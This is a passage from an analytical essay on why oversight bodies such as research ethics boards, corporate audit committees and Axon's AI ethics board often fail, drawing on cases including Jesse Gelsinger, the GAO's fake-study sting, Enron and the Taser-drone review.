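That makes 91 items in 150 minutes, or about 1.6 minutes each. Even if the members had discussed only the 18 new studies, they would have had about 8 minutes for each. Many boards coped by asking one or two members to read each protocol and summarise it for the others. At some of these boards, the other members said little unless a reader raised a concern.

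The boards paid even less attention to studies already under way. The inspectors watched one board approve several annual reviews and amendments in the last 15 minutes of a meeting. A member of another board said he looked through the annual summaries during the meeting to see whether a patient had died, and generally asked no questions if none had. The six centres seldom sent anyone to observe the research.

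One ethics board received about 200 reports of harm a month from trials running at many hospitals, but the reports came with too little context to be useful. The trials' data monitoring committees could often compare the treatment groups, but the inspectors found little communication between these committees and the ethics boards.

Weak information also undermined the boards' formal power, because the power to suspend a study is of little use if the board cannot tell whether researchers have obeyed. In an earlier inquiry into trials of four medical devices, the same office had found that researchers implanted a device in three times as many people as the board had approved, and continued a study for six weeks after the board had suspended it.

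The inspectors did not claim that harm was widespread, and two professional associations thought some of their language alarmist. Two years later, Grob told Congress in *Protecting Human Subjects* (2000) that HHS had taken promising steps but acted on few of the recommendations.

The sociologist Laura Stark observed the meetings of three boards for *Behind Closed Doors* (2012). She found that members looked for clues to researchers' character in their applications, and took spelling mistakes and inconsistencies as signs that a researcher might also be careless with people. Members also relied on how their board had handled similar studies. Both habits are understandable when the application is nearly all the evidence a board has, but they favour researchers who know how to write one.

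### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of an inherited disorder that prevents the liver from clearing ammonia from the blood. He controlled it with drugs and a strict diet. In September 1999 he joined a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, in which doctors infused volunteers with a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the faulty gene. It was an early safety trial, so nobody expected it to cure him. He died four days after the infusion.

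The FDA then investigated. According to House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), the record of a hearing held in 2009, it concluded that the researchers had broken several rules, including those on informed consent, and that the lead researcher had a potential financial interest in the results. Three of the problems concerned what the researchers knew and whom they told:

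- Earlier volunteers had suffered liver reactions serious enough that the trial's own rules required the researchers to pause and consult the FDA. They didn't do so.
- Monkeys had died after receiving high doses of a similar virus. The consent form that patients signed did not mention this.
- Gelsinger's ammonia level just before the infusion was above the trial's limit. The doctors went ahead.

The Justice Department later brought civil claims alleging that the harm to earlier patients should have ended the study, and that the reports the researchers sent to the FDA, the National Institutes of Health and the review boards misrepresented what had happened to those patients. In 2005 the University of Pennsylvania and a children's hospital in Washington settled for a little over $500,000 each. Neither institution admitted wrongdoing, and the researchers maintained that they had acted properly.

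If the government was right, this case strongly supports the information explanation. The boards could have suspended the trial, and the kind of event that would have justified suspending it had already occurred, but they did not receive an accurate account of it. An accurate report would have given them an occasion to use their veto. It might still not have saved Gelsinger, because members could have seen the liver reactions and let the trial continue, as the Vioxx safety board did with heart problems.

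### Who decides that something is research

A study reaches an IRB only if someone decides it belongs there. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defined research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", and the current definition is almost the same. University of South Alabama's *Common Rule Revisions* (2019) summarises the definition of a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Even then, the federal rules apply only if a federal agency conducts or funds the work, if the work tests an FDA-regulated product, or if the institution has agreed to follow them.

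These definitions leave room for judgement, and a researcher in a hurry has a reason to read them narrowly. Federal guidance therefore advises that researchers should not decide whether their own study is exempt, as GAO notes.

Facebook's emotion experiment shows how much this step can matter. For a week in January 2012, the company altered the news feeds of 689,003 users, hiding some of their friends' positive posts from one group and some of the negative ones from another. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote.

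The experiment intervened in people's lives to learn something general about human behaviour, so it seems to fit both definitions. But Facebook is a private company and was not using federal money, so no rule required it to consult an IRB. Hancock's university, Cornell, did have an IRB, which decided after Facebook had collected the data that no review was needed. It concluded that Hancock was not directly engaged in human research, because Facebook had run the experiment independently and he had seen only the results, not data on identifiable users.

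The paper said that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data use policy. *Forbes* reported that the policy did not mention research until May 2012, four months after the experiment. The journal published an expression of concern, saying that the company's practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting users opt out.

Both decisions about review were defensible under the rules, but together they meant that no board with the power to refuse the experiment considered whether it was acceptable. The Facebook case supports the agenda explanation, and unusually, outsiders can identify the item missing from the agenda. It also supports the power explanation, since Facebook was free to go ahead whatever Cornell's board thought. Axon, which makes Tasers, later bypassed its ethics board in a similar way by announcing a product use that the board had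 not reviewed.

A board might well have approved the study. Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and lawyer, argued at the time that a board could properly have allowed such an experiment without full consent because the risk to each user was small.

The definition of research can also be too broad. In more than 100 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, doctors followed a short checklist when inserting catheters, while researchers at Johns Hopkins University recorded infections. The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to zero within three months. The university's IRB had considered the project exempt from full review. In 2007 the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that oversees IRBs, disagreed, and data collection stopped. It resumed in early 2008 after a public outcry. It is hard to see whom the office was protecting, since the checklist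 asked doctors only to do things they already knew they should do, such as washing their hands.

Many social scientists make the same complaint about reviews of surveys and interviews. HHS and other agencies accepted part of it in 2017, when they exempted more kinds of low-risk work and dropped the annual re-review of many minimal-risk studies. This probably also helps participants in dangerous trials, because boards have more time to review those trials. But more now depends on whoever decides beforehand how much review each study needs.

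### One fake study, three boards

In 2008 and 2009 the GAO ran an undercover test of IRBs, which Kutz (2009) described to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*. Investigators invented a medical device company with a mailbox for an office, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a gel that was supposed to help women heal after abdominal surgery. They sent their proposal to three independent boards, which they chose because these seemed to require less paperwork than others.

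Two of the boards sent back such thorough questions that the investigators gave up. One asked for the results of animal tests mentioned in the protocol, which did not exist. The other asked for the diagram on which the researcher would record incisions. One of its members later called the proposal the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

The remaining board, Coast IRB of Colorado, asked for a consent form that a ten-year-old could read. It then approved the study unanimously, and its minutes described the gel as "probably very safe".

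The protocol called for a litre of the gel but did not identify 97.5% of the gel's contents. The subcommittee chairman said at the House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing that the head of Coast's board had voted for the study without reading the whole protocol, relying on a colleague's review.

The test provides little evidence of how often boards fail. Even if the GAO had picked the three boards at random, one failure in three would be compatible with a true failure rate from about 1% to 91% (95% confidence interval). An FDA official also told the hearing that a device this risky would have needed approval from both the agency and the board, so a real company could not lawfully have started the trial with only Coast's approval.

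It is more useful as an experiment on information, because all three boards had the same formal power and saw essentially the same protocol. The comparison is imperfect because the investigators also told Coast, falsely, that the FDA had already cleared the gel for sale, and the board took this as a reason to skip a risk assessment. But a search of the FDA's public database would have found no such clearance. According to the chairman, one of Coast's doctors asked whether the claim was true, then told his colleagues he would recommend approval either way.

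Coast had access to the information it needed. When Congress wrote to the company months later, Coast's staff took only a few hours to establish that the study was a sham. They could have done the same before the vote, but nobody at Coast had a strong reason to look until Congress wrote. Giving this board more documents would probably have achieved little unless someone also made it read them.

The other two boards rejected the proposal because it was dangerous and badly documented, but neither questioned the forged licence or the invented career, and better information would have helped them there. A more skilled forger with plausible animal data might have got further. The boards' requests for documents still made deception harder, and the GAO's investigators said they lacked the expertise to fake them.

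Coast's record suggests that the approval was part of a pattern. A member of the subcommittee counted 356 proposals over five years in documents the company had supplied, and Coast had approved all of them. Seven board members voted on each proposal, and only one of the 2,492 votes was against. Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, disputed the count. He said that the company had reviewed more studies than that, that the figures might cover only the ones it had audited, and that some audits had reversed earlier approvals.

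IRBs can demand changes, so a good one may make most bad proposals acceptable and seldom have to refuse one. It is harder to explain one dissenting vote in 2,492 this way.

Boards also disagree about real studies. The psychiatrist Robert Klitzman interviewed 46 board chairs, members and administrators for *The Ethics Police?* (2015) and found that boards often treat the same study differently. His interviewees tended to attribute this to local community values, but Klitzman thought members' personalities and each institution's history explained more of it.

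### Choosing one's own reviewer

If boards differ, a company that can choose its board has another kind of agenda control. It can look for a lenient board or try several until one approves, which is known as IRB shopping. If each board independently had a 90% chance of refusing a particular dangerous study, a company that approached five boards would have a 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% chance of at least one approval. Real boards' decisions are not independent, since a very bad study will alarm most of them, and this lowers the chance. But a company that knows which boards are lenient can have a much higher chance than 41%.

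In 2002, the FDA considered a rule requiring researchers to disclose earlier reviews of the same study. It dropped the idea in January 2006, after 55 public comments gave it little reason to think shopping was common. It also noted that companies may approach several boards for legitimate reasons, such as speed. Coast then used the decision in its marketing, offering a coupon for a free review worth $1,300 and inviting customers to compare its services with another board's.

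The GAO also set up a fictitious board, whose president was a dog, according to evidence at the hearing. The board advertised "Fast Approval!" and registered with HHS through an online form. Five real companies enquired about its services, and another applied to it to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery. A coordinator for that trial later said the board was chosen for its low price and quick turnaround. Because the trial used neither federal money nor an FDA-regulated product, the fake board could have authorised the new site without registering with anyone.

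Commercial boards depend on fees from the companies whose studies they review, and their share of the market has grown. GAO found that independent boards reviewed 25% of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021. It also found that mergers, some financed by private equity, reduced the number of these boards. In *Government Watchdog Report Reveals Conflicts of Interest and Flawed Oversight* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2023), three senators argued that private equity ownership made conflicts of interest worse.

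That may be right, but the two boards that turned down the GAO's gel were also independent, so payment by the customer does not by itself make a board approve whatever it is sent. University boards have conflicts of interest too. At one of the centres the inspectors visited in 1998, research brought in nearly $200 million, about a quarter of the operating budget, and some hospitals housed their IRB in the office that sought research contracts.

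A shortage of expertise doesn't explain Coast's approval either. Five of the seven people who voted for the gel had medical backgrounds, and the main reviewer was an obstetrician and gynaecologist, although the 1998 inspectors found that many boards lacked the scientific knowledge to assess advanced work such as gene testing. After the hearing Coast stopped taking on new FDA-regulated studies, and it later closed.

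Nobody knows how well the roughly 2,300 boards that remained in 2023 protect participants. The FDA had averaged 133 inspections a year and OHRP aimed for three or four, but both mainly checked whether boards followed procedure. Neither had assessed whether the reviews made participants safer. At the GAO's urging, HHS consulted experts in 2023 and 2024 on how to measure this, but it did not adopt a new method.

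OHRP has since lost much of its capacity to try. The administration disbanded OHRP's outside advisory committee, whose recent work had included guidance on AI in human research (Holland & Knight, 2025). In July 2025 it also dismissed the office's director, Molly Klote, six months into her job (Defino, 2025, *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule*). The FDA, by contrast, now plans to visit each independent board at least once every five years, after finding that these boards handled about half of the research it regulates but received fewer than 5% of its inspections.

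## Audit committees: what changed when the law gave them power

Research ethics boards have had a veto for as long as US law has required them, so it is hard to tell how much the veto itself adds. Audit committees allow a rough before-and-after comparison, because Congress gave them much more power in 2002.

An audit committee is a small group of directors who oversee a company's accounts on behalf of its board. Managers prepare the accounts, then an outside accounting firm, the external auditor, examines them and gives an opinion on whether they fairly present the company's finances. The committee oversees the managers, especially the chief executive and the chief financial officer. The managers keep the financial records and know the business, while committee members have other jobs and meet a few times a year, so the managers normally write the committee's papers.

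The auditor could give the committee an independent source of information, since it sees the books and takes no part in running the company. But an auditor that owes its job to the chief financial officer has a reason to avoid embarrassing that officer. *Furthering Our Special Relationship*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of auditors, traces audit committees to this problem. After a fraud at the drug company McKesson & Robbins in the late 1930s, the New York Stock Exchange and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recommended that directors from outside management nominate the auditor. Sixty years later, many companies still left the choice largely to managers.

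### What Enron's directors knew

The energy trader Enron was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt in December 2001. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained more than a million pages of documents and interviewed 13 past and present Enron directors for its report, *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002).

On paper, Enron's audit committee was fairly strong. Its charter made it responsible for ensuring the auditor's independence and approving major accounting choices. Its chairman, Robert Jaedicke, was a former accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school, and only one of the six members seemed unfamiliar with complex accounting. Committee meetings lasted one to two hours, and committee chairmen usually worked out the agenda with managers by telephone beforehand.

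At a 90-minute meeting in February 1999, the auditor, Arthur Andersen, gave Enron's audit committee one page that rated four areas of the company's accounting as high risk. In notes that the members did not receive, David Duncan, the partner in charge, listed nine high-risk practices and wrote that many of them "push limits". A lawyer for one of his colleagues later wrote that Duncan had told the committee this. Jaedicke remembered hearing that the transactions were complex, but not that they pushed limits. When the lawyer wrote, Andersen was facing a criminal trial for destroying Enron documents and had an interest in showing that it had warned somebody. But the page of ratings exists, and Andersen gave similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001. At the 1999 meeting, Andersen recommended no change, and no member objected or asked for a second opinion.

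The full board also approved the LJM partnerships, investment funds that Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, set up and ran while keeping his job at Enron. The funds mainly did business with Enron, which put Fastow on both sides of the deals. They often bought Enron's assets so that it could report more cash and less debt. Andersen insisted that the board approve the arrangement. An Andersen accountant asked in an email why any director "in his or her right mind" would do so.

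Enron's board approved the first partnership in June 1999, during a one-hour telephone meeting that also covered a stock split, a power plant and a new corporate jet. The directors had received the papers by fax three days earlier, and the accounting quarter ended two days after the meeting. They did not take the late submission as a warning, though Aghion and Tirole's wise principal would have.

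The audit committee's job was then to review the LJM deals once a year. In February 2000 it received one sheet of paper listing eight deals, each described in ten words or fewer, and discussed them for 15 to 30 minutes, or about two to four minutes per deal. A year later it discussed 12 deals in the same amount of time. No member asked to see the approval forms, most of which were only a few pages long. The largest item on the second list was "Raptors I, II, III, IV", a set of transactions meant to protect Enron from falls in the value of its investments. Although the list named four Raptors, the directors later maintained that they had known of only three.

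All 13 directors denied that they had failed in their duty. Herbert Winokur, who had chaired the finance committee, told the senators that the board could not be blamed for problems "that have been concealed from us". He had a point. In February 2001, 14 senior Andersen partners met to discuss whether to drop Enron as a client, and spent much of the meeting on Fastow's conflict of interest. Andersen briefed the audit committee a week later, but the company secretary's notes record only that accounting rules had "not kept up" with Enron's practices and needed some interpretation. The directors said they never learned of Andersen's misgivings, or that Andersen had removed a senior partner from his Enron role at Enron's request. Managers had also told the finance committee to expect the second LJM fund to return about 18% a year, while LJM told its investors that it had made 69%.

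The subcommittee agreed that managers had sometimes misled the board, but found that much of what was wrong had been visible to the directors. They knew about the risky accounting and Fastow's two roles, and had seen a presentation showing that $27 billion of Enron's $60 billion in assets was held in affiliates outside its balance sheet.

The episode that best supports the subcommittee concerns Fastow's pay. In October 2000 the finance committee wanted to know how much he was earning from LJM. Charles LeMaistre, who chaired the compensation committee, asked Enron's pay officer for the outside income of all top executives, without naming Fastow, because he did not want to start gossip. He asked twice, did not get the information and let the matter drop. A year later, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that Fastow made millions from LJM, LeMaistre and another director telephoned Fastow,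 who admitted to making $45 million. The board put him on leave the next day.

So the board had the power to act, and a blunt telephone call would probably have produced the information a year earlier. The cost explanation fits this better than the other two explanations do. A majority of the outside directors had some financial tie to Enron beyond their ordinary pay, which was about $350,000 a year. They described relations on the board as harmonious and could remember anyone dissenting only twice in many years.

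### What section 301 gave audit committees

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law on 30 July 2002, three weeks after the Senate report. Section 301 works through the stock exchanges, which may not list a company unless its audit committee meets certain conditions. FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Requiring Listing Standards for Audit Committee Independence* (2003) gives December 2003 as the deadline for the exchanges to adopt them. Under the Act:

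- every member must be independent of the company's management;
- the committee appoints, pays and oversees the auditor, and resolves its disagreements with managers;
- the committee can hire its own lawyers and other advisers;
- the company must provide the money for the auditor and these advisers, in an amount the committee decides;
- the committee must have a procedure for receiving complaints about accounting, including anonymous ones from employees.

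Most of these provisions add formal power, while the complaints procedure adds an independent channel. If lack of power had been the main problem, we would expect committees to have taken charge of the auditor soon after 2003.

The Act changed much else at the same time, so nobody can credit an improvement after 2002 to section 301 alone. It stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, created the PCAOB to inspect auditors, and made chief executives and chief financial officers certify their companies' accounts. Andersen's collapse must have frightened the remaining audit firms too. Nearly all these changes pushed in the same direction, so it is easier to draw a conclusion where little improved.

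### Auditors' accounts, before and after

Three sets of interviews with auditors, who see many audit committees at work, cover the period. *Corporate governance and the audit process* (Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright, 2002) drew on semi-structured interviews with 36 auditors in 1999 and 2000. The auditors regarded management as the main driver of corporate governance, although governance is supposed to restrain management. Several said that their clients' audit committees typically lacked the power to be effective.

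In 2006 the same researchers, Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright, interviewed 30 managers and partners at three of the four largest accounting firms. Their paper, *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (2010), reported a large improvement in audit committees, which were more active, more expert and, in the auditors' view, more powerful. Auditors met with them more than six times a year on average, up from two or three times in 2000. But many auditors said that company managers were still the driving force in appointing and dismissing audit firms. Committees also tended to be passive in disputes over the accounts, which auditors and company managers often tried to settle before the committee heard of them. About half of the auditors said that talking to the committee did not help to resolve such disputes.

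A more recent follow-up found much the same pattern. According to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, researchers interviewed 21 partners at the four largest firms, who averaged almost 27 years' experience. The partners considered committees more diligent, independent and technically capable than in the past, and spoke informally with committee chairs more often. But they still thought that the chief executive or chief financial officer often had the most influence over hiring and firing the auditor. Managers and auditors typically resolved contentious accounting issues before they reached the committee.

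These samples are small and drawn from different people, and the auditors reported their impressions of who had influence. Still, the law explicitly transferred two powers, choosing the auditor and settling disputes, and after years of practice auditors continued to describe both as largely controlled by managers. This is close to what one would expect from Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. Managers work with the auditor every day, so a committee that sees the auditor every couple of months will naturally ask managers how the audit firm is doing.

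Managers' influence may not do much harm. A committee could reasonably follow a chief financial officer's advice that an audit team is slow or badly staffed. *Auditor Hiring Control*, a working paper with its own data on managers' continued involvement, notes that it was unclear whether their involvement affects how companies report their results. The early settlement of disputes is also ambiguous. Under the rule of anticipated reactions, a chief financial officer might give way to the auditor because he does not want the argument to reach the committee.

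In a 2007 article, Stuart Turley and Mahbub Zaman studied the audit committee of one large British company by interviewing people inside and around it. They found that the committee had its most important effects through informal contacts outside its meetings. People in the company used it as an ally or an arbiter, and sometimes as a threat. Minutes would miss most of this influence. One company is limited evidence about others, but the finding is a good reason not to treat every private settlement as a defeat for the committee. Judging whether a settlement was a defeat would require comparing it with what the auditor had first asked for, which the interview studies did not do.

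The evidence is mixed on whether managers tell tougher boards less. Auditors and committees clearly talk more than they did before 2002, but managers who settle disputes early keep an independent committee from hearing both sides.

Committees sometimes restrict information themselves. US auditors must now describe critical audit matters, the parts of the audit that required especially difficult judgement, in their published reports. The American Accounting Association summary mentions tension when committees press auditors to limit the wording to protect sensitive information. A committee set up partly for investors' benefit then helps decide what investors read.

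### Real oversight and ceremony

Committee members give a more favourable account than auditors do. Cohen, Hayes and colleagues interviewed 22 experienced directors for *The effectiveness of SOX regulation*. The directors said the Act had improved committees' monitoring, and credited its requirements on financial expertise and internal controls. Directors have an interest in saying they do their job well, but auditors, who have less reason to flatter them, also report the improvement.

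Mark Beasley and colleagues interviewed 42 members of US audit committees for a study published in 2009. They wanted to know whether committees really monitored the accounts or mainly performed a ceremony that made the company look respectable. They found that many members worked hard at monitoring and tried to avoid joining committees that existed for show, but parts of the process still seemed ceremonial.

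The question is easier to study in Britain, because listed companies there publish a report on what the audit committee did. *What do audit committees do?* (Al-Shaer, Malik and Zaman, 2021) analysed 648 of these reports from large companies for 2013 and 2014. Almost all mentioned a review of the financial statements, and 86% mentioned a review of the external audit process. Only 27% mentioned reviewing fraud and crime, and 31% mentioned reviewing whether the company could stay in business. Few committees reported investigating anything themselves. They mostly reviewed documents and processes, and described this in general terms.

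A committee may have investigated something and chosen not to publish it, and a financially healthy company has little reason to discuss its survival. But Enron's audit committee also mostly reviewed what managers submitted.

### Do stronger committees produce better accounts?

Many studies compare companies' records. *Redefining Perceived Boundaries* (Cunningham, Stein and colleagues, 2025) lists studies linking committees that are independent and expert and that meet often to fewer corrections of published accounts, less fraud and fewer weaknesses in financial controls. *The role of audit committees in managing relationships with external auditors* found, in 2,393 observations from after the Act, that stronger committees demanded more assurance from auditors and were less likely to dismiss them. This fits the hope that a strong committee protects an auditor from managers' displeasure.

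The results are less uniform than such a list suggests. Wu, Habib and Weil (2012), in *Audit Committee Effectiveness*, cite an earlier count of 39 studies that tested whether committees with financial experts, narrowly defined, work better. Of these, 22 found a statistically significant positive link. Chance alone would produce about one such result (39 × 0.025 ≈ 1), so the association is very probably real, even allowing for journals' preference for positive findings. But of 16 studies that used a broader definition, half found no significant link.

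The bigger difficulty, as in research on boards generally, is telling cause from effect. Companies whose accounts are already good may appoint financial experts partly to advertise that fact. Wu and colleagues regard this as a major weakness of the research. They also point out that interviews with people who serve on committees, or work with them, often contradict the statistical findings.

The available data are also of limited use in choosing between power and information. Researchers can count meetings and look up directors' careers, but company filings do not record who proposed an agenda item or what managers left out of the committee's papers. A company with an expert, independent committee that met eight times would look strong in these data even if the chief financial officer had planned all eight meetings.

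### Getting round the managers

One way committees have come to depend less on managers is by holding private sessions, where they meet the auditor with no managers in the room. New York Stock Exchange rules require these sessions periodically. Scheduling them regularly is better than holding them on request, because an auditor who has to ask for one alerts managers that something is wrong.

Enron's audit committee held private sessions too. Jaedicke testified that even in those sessions, Andersen's usual answer to members' questions about the transactions was "one of comfort". Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it from consulting, and had helped to design some of the structures it was auditing. When a senator asked Jaedicke whether he had ever known an auditor to admit being too close to management, he replied that such an auditor "would not last very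 long". No committee member had ever telephoned Andersen directly. An auditor needs to be safe if it speaks up in a private session, which is the best argument for taking the choice of auditor away from managers.

Audit chairs now seem to talk to auditors far more. In the PCAOB's *2025 Conversations With Audit Committee Chairs* (2026), chairs praised calls before meetings, private sessions and unscheduled conversations for building trust and avoiding surprises in formal meetings. The chair learns of problems early this way, but the other members may hear about a problem only once the chair considers it solved.

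Internal audit offers another route. Internal auditors are employees who check the company's controls and records, and their head usually answers to the audit committee as well as to a senior executive. According to Cunningham, Hayne and colleagues, who interviewed 29 heads of internal audit, only this person and the chief executive, among managers, have such a reporting line to the board.

WorldCom shows how valuable a direct line between internal audit and the audit committee can be. In June 2002 Cynthia Cooper, the telephone company's head of internal audit, found that it had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary expenses as investments. The chief financial officer asked her to postpone the audit. She went to the chairman of the audit committee instead, and within about two weeks the board had dismissed the chief financial officer. Sarbanes-Oxley became law a month later, so the committee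 did this without the new powers, but it relied on an employee who was willing to bypass her boss.

The chair can also take over the agenda. *Effective audit committee leadership* (2020) collects advice from audit chairs in a discussion group run by Tapestry Networks with support from the accounting firm EY. One chair learned on taking the job that managers chose the topics with little input from the committee, and said this was "the first thing I addressed". Another spent an hour before each meeting going through the head of internal audit's presentation line by line. Some restricted appendices, because managers could bury important material in them. Yet one chair still set the agenda with the chief financial officer and the chief accounting officer, whose work the committee was there to check. Some consultation is unavoidable, because managers know things that the chair would otherwise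 miss.

Even a chair who fully controls the agenda may not have room on it for every subject. Cunningham and colleagues interviewed 29 audit committee members about newer risks, such as cybersecurity and environmental reporting. In 54% of the cases they examined, the audit committee had taken on the new subject, sometimes reluctantly, because the board treated the committee as the default choice. In 38%, it had left the subject to another committee or the full board. Keeping a subject away from a busy committee is sensible if someone else actually oversees it.

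### When nobody has to tell the board

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under that state's *Caremark* decision of 1996 and later cases, directors breach their duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting important risks to the board, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore its warnings. Shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf, but these claims are very hard to win because they require bad faith, not just poor judgement.

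*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker. In 2015 its products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Blue Bell recalled everything it sold and laid off more than a third of its workers. A shareholder sued, and a lower court dismissed his claim, partly because the company had safety manuals, government inspections and managers who reported to the board on operations.

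The Delaware Supreme Court revived the claim. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. In the years before the deaths, managers had received alarming test results and inspection reports. The minutes contained no sign that they had passed these on to the board, though it did hear some favourable news. The court held that letting managers mention safety when they saw fit was not a board-level reporting system. It considered food safety "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream.

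The Delaware Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to Boeing in September 2021. Two 737 MAX airliners had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software acting on a faulty sensor reading had repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing's audit committee was responsible for risk but concentrated on financial risk. No committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety, and the board set aside no regular time to discuss it. Employees' safety complaints had no established route to the directors. Managers reported on safety when they chose to, and what they sent was mostly favourable or about business strategy. After the first crash, the court found, the directors accepted managers' assurances that the aircraft was safe. The court let the shareholders' claim against the directors proceed.

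Both courts ruled before trial, so they had to assume that the shareholders' well-supported allegations were true, and a fuller record might have helped the directors. But both boards had ample formal power, including the power to dismiss the chief executive, and both cases depended on agendas and information. The courts also found a way around a problem Bachrach and Baratz identified, which is that it is hard to prove anything from a subject's absence. Once the law expects a board to discuss its company's most dangerous risk regularly, minutes that never mention that risk become evidence against the directors.

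The duty is still modest. It requires directors to try, but unlike some of the reporting duties now written for AI companies, it does not specify what a report must contain or how often it must arrive. A board might well satisfy it by scheduling quarterly safety reports and receiving reassuring ones from managers, even though the reviews that Enron's committees scheduled did not prevent the company's collapse.

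Boeing's directors settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to appoint another director with experience in aviation or product safety, and to create an ombudsperson role to hear concerns from employees who did certification work for the regulator.

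## Company ethics boards at Axon, Google and DeepMind

Technology companies began to set up ethics boards in the 2010s. A company creates such a board by choice, picks its first members and can close it. The boards have neither the powers nor the legal duties of corporate directors. Axon's board left the fullest record, because its members published reports while they served and again after most of them had resigned.

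### Axon's board before the drones

Axon Enterprise makes Taser stun guns and is the largest American producer of police body cameras. In 2018 it set up an AI ethics board of outside academics, technologists, lawyers and current or former police officials. The board could advise on new products but not approve them.

The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes the board's terms with Axon. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two annual meetings. The company promised in writing to let the board discuss any new police technology that might carry substantial ethical risks, and to consult the board before launching a product that raised ethical concerns. Members signed confidentiality agreements covering products in development but could talk freely about anything Axon had made public.

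Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited to join its ethics board declined, including some of the people it most wanted. In April 2018, about 40 organisations wrote to the board, urging it to rule out live face recognition on body cameras.

At the ethics board's first meetings, Axon's presentations left members little time for discussion. In one case, members learned of a product shortly before the meeting where they were to discuss it. They blamed inexperience rather than bad faith, and Axon responded by sending briefings and short videos in advance. It also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, to help staff the board, and the centre's staff then drafted the agendas. In June 2019 the members wrote that Axon had always given them the information they asked for. That does not cover information they did not think to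 request, but few company boards get as much control over their own meetings.

The board's best-known success was on face recognition. In 2019 it advised that the technology was too unreliable, and performed too unevenly across races, sexes and ages, to justify using it on body cameras. Axon agreed not to develop face matching, though only "given the current state of the technology", as the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board* records. Axon gave up fairly little by agreeing. It had told the board that none of its staff were working on a face-matching product, and body camera batteries could not have powered continuous scanning for a whole shift. Campaigners were pressing for the same decision, so the board does not deserve all the credit.

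Licence plate readers are probably better evidence of the board's influence, because Axon had already announced the product. The Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work* reports that the company adopted nearly all the board's recommendations for Fleet 3, a police car camera system that reads plates. Axon also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media. It rejected the board's advice on other occasions, and members accepted this as part of an advisory job.

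### A year on one drone

In 2021 Axon told the board about ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot and fire remotely. A Taser's maximum range was then about 25 feet, so officers facing an armed person often used a gun. A Taser on a drone might save that person's life without putting an officer at risk. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) gives the former members' account of the board's review, which lasted more than a year.

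The board largely chose its own question. Members thought some uses, such as crowd control and border patrol, did not deserve further consideration. They limited the review to the use they found most persuasive, replacing police gunfire when getting close to someone would endanger an officer, and to a small pilot instead of a general release. They then designed the pilot themselves, adding many conditions to the few Axon had proposed:

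- a supervisor would have to unlock the weapon before an officer could fire it;
- local legislators would have to authorise its use;
- the public would get video and a report on each incident;
- Axon would be able to disable the drones of a police force that misused them.

Axon also agreed to pay for a review of research on whether Tasers make police use more force overall. The reviewer found only three studies with much evidence about cause and effect. In Chicago, use of force rose by 10% after officers received Tasers, and officers did not use guns any less. Force declined again after Axon changed its training materials. A British study found that officers used force 23% more often on shifts with Tasers, but the more aggressive officers may have been the first to sign up for them. In Las Vegas, officers used Tasers in place of more serious force, but only in a training exercise where nobody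 was in danger.

In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against the pilot, even assuming Axon would adopt every safeguard. The four in favour noted that American police had shot and killed more than a thousand people in the past year, and thought a few cities should try the drone. The majority also took the possible reduction in shootings seriously, but did not trust the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies to follow the rules, or believe Axon could track who was using its weapons. Barry Friedman, the law professor who chaired the meeting, called it the board's most fraught ever, according to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*.

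Axon's board almost certainly had 12 members, though accounts differ. The Policing Project's press release *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) gives the number as 13, and trade magazines repeated it. But the same release gives the vote as 8 to 4, which makes 12, and the former members later wrote of "eight of the twelve members".

On the evidence so far, this was a well-run advisory process. The members had time, access and research of their own choosing, and they wrote the proposal they voted on. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, whoever writes the proposal has the stronger position, but the model assumes that the vote decides the outcome.

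### Drones for schools

On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, while police waited more than an hour before confronting him. The following Tuesday, an Axon employee warned Friedman that the company was about to announce armed drones for schools and that the board had about 48 hours to respond, according to the news site Protocol, as cited in *Axon Ethics Board members resign after company announces plans* (Henriquez, 2022).

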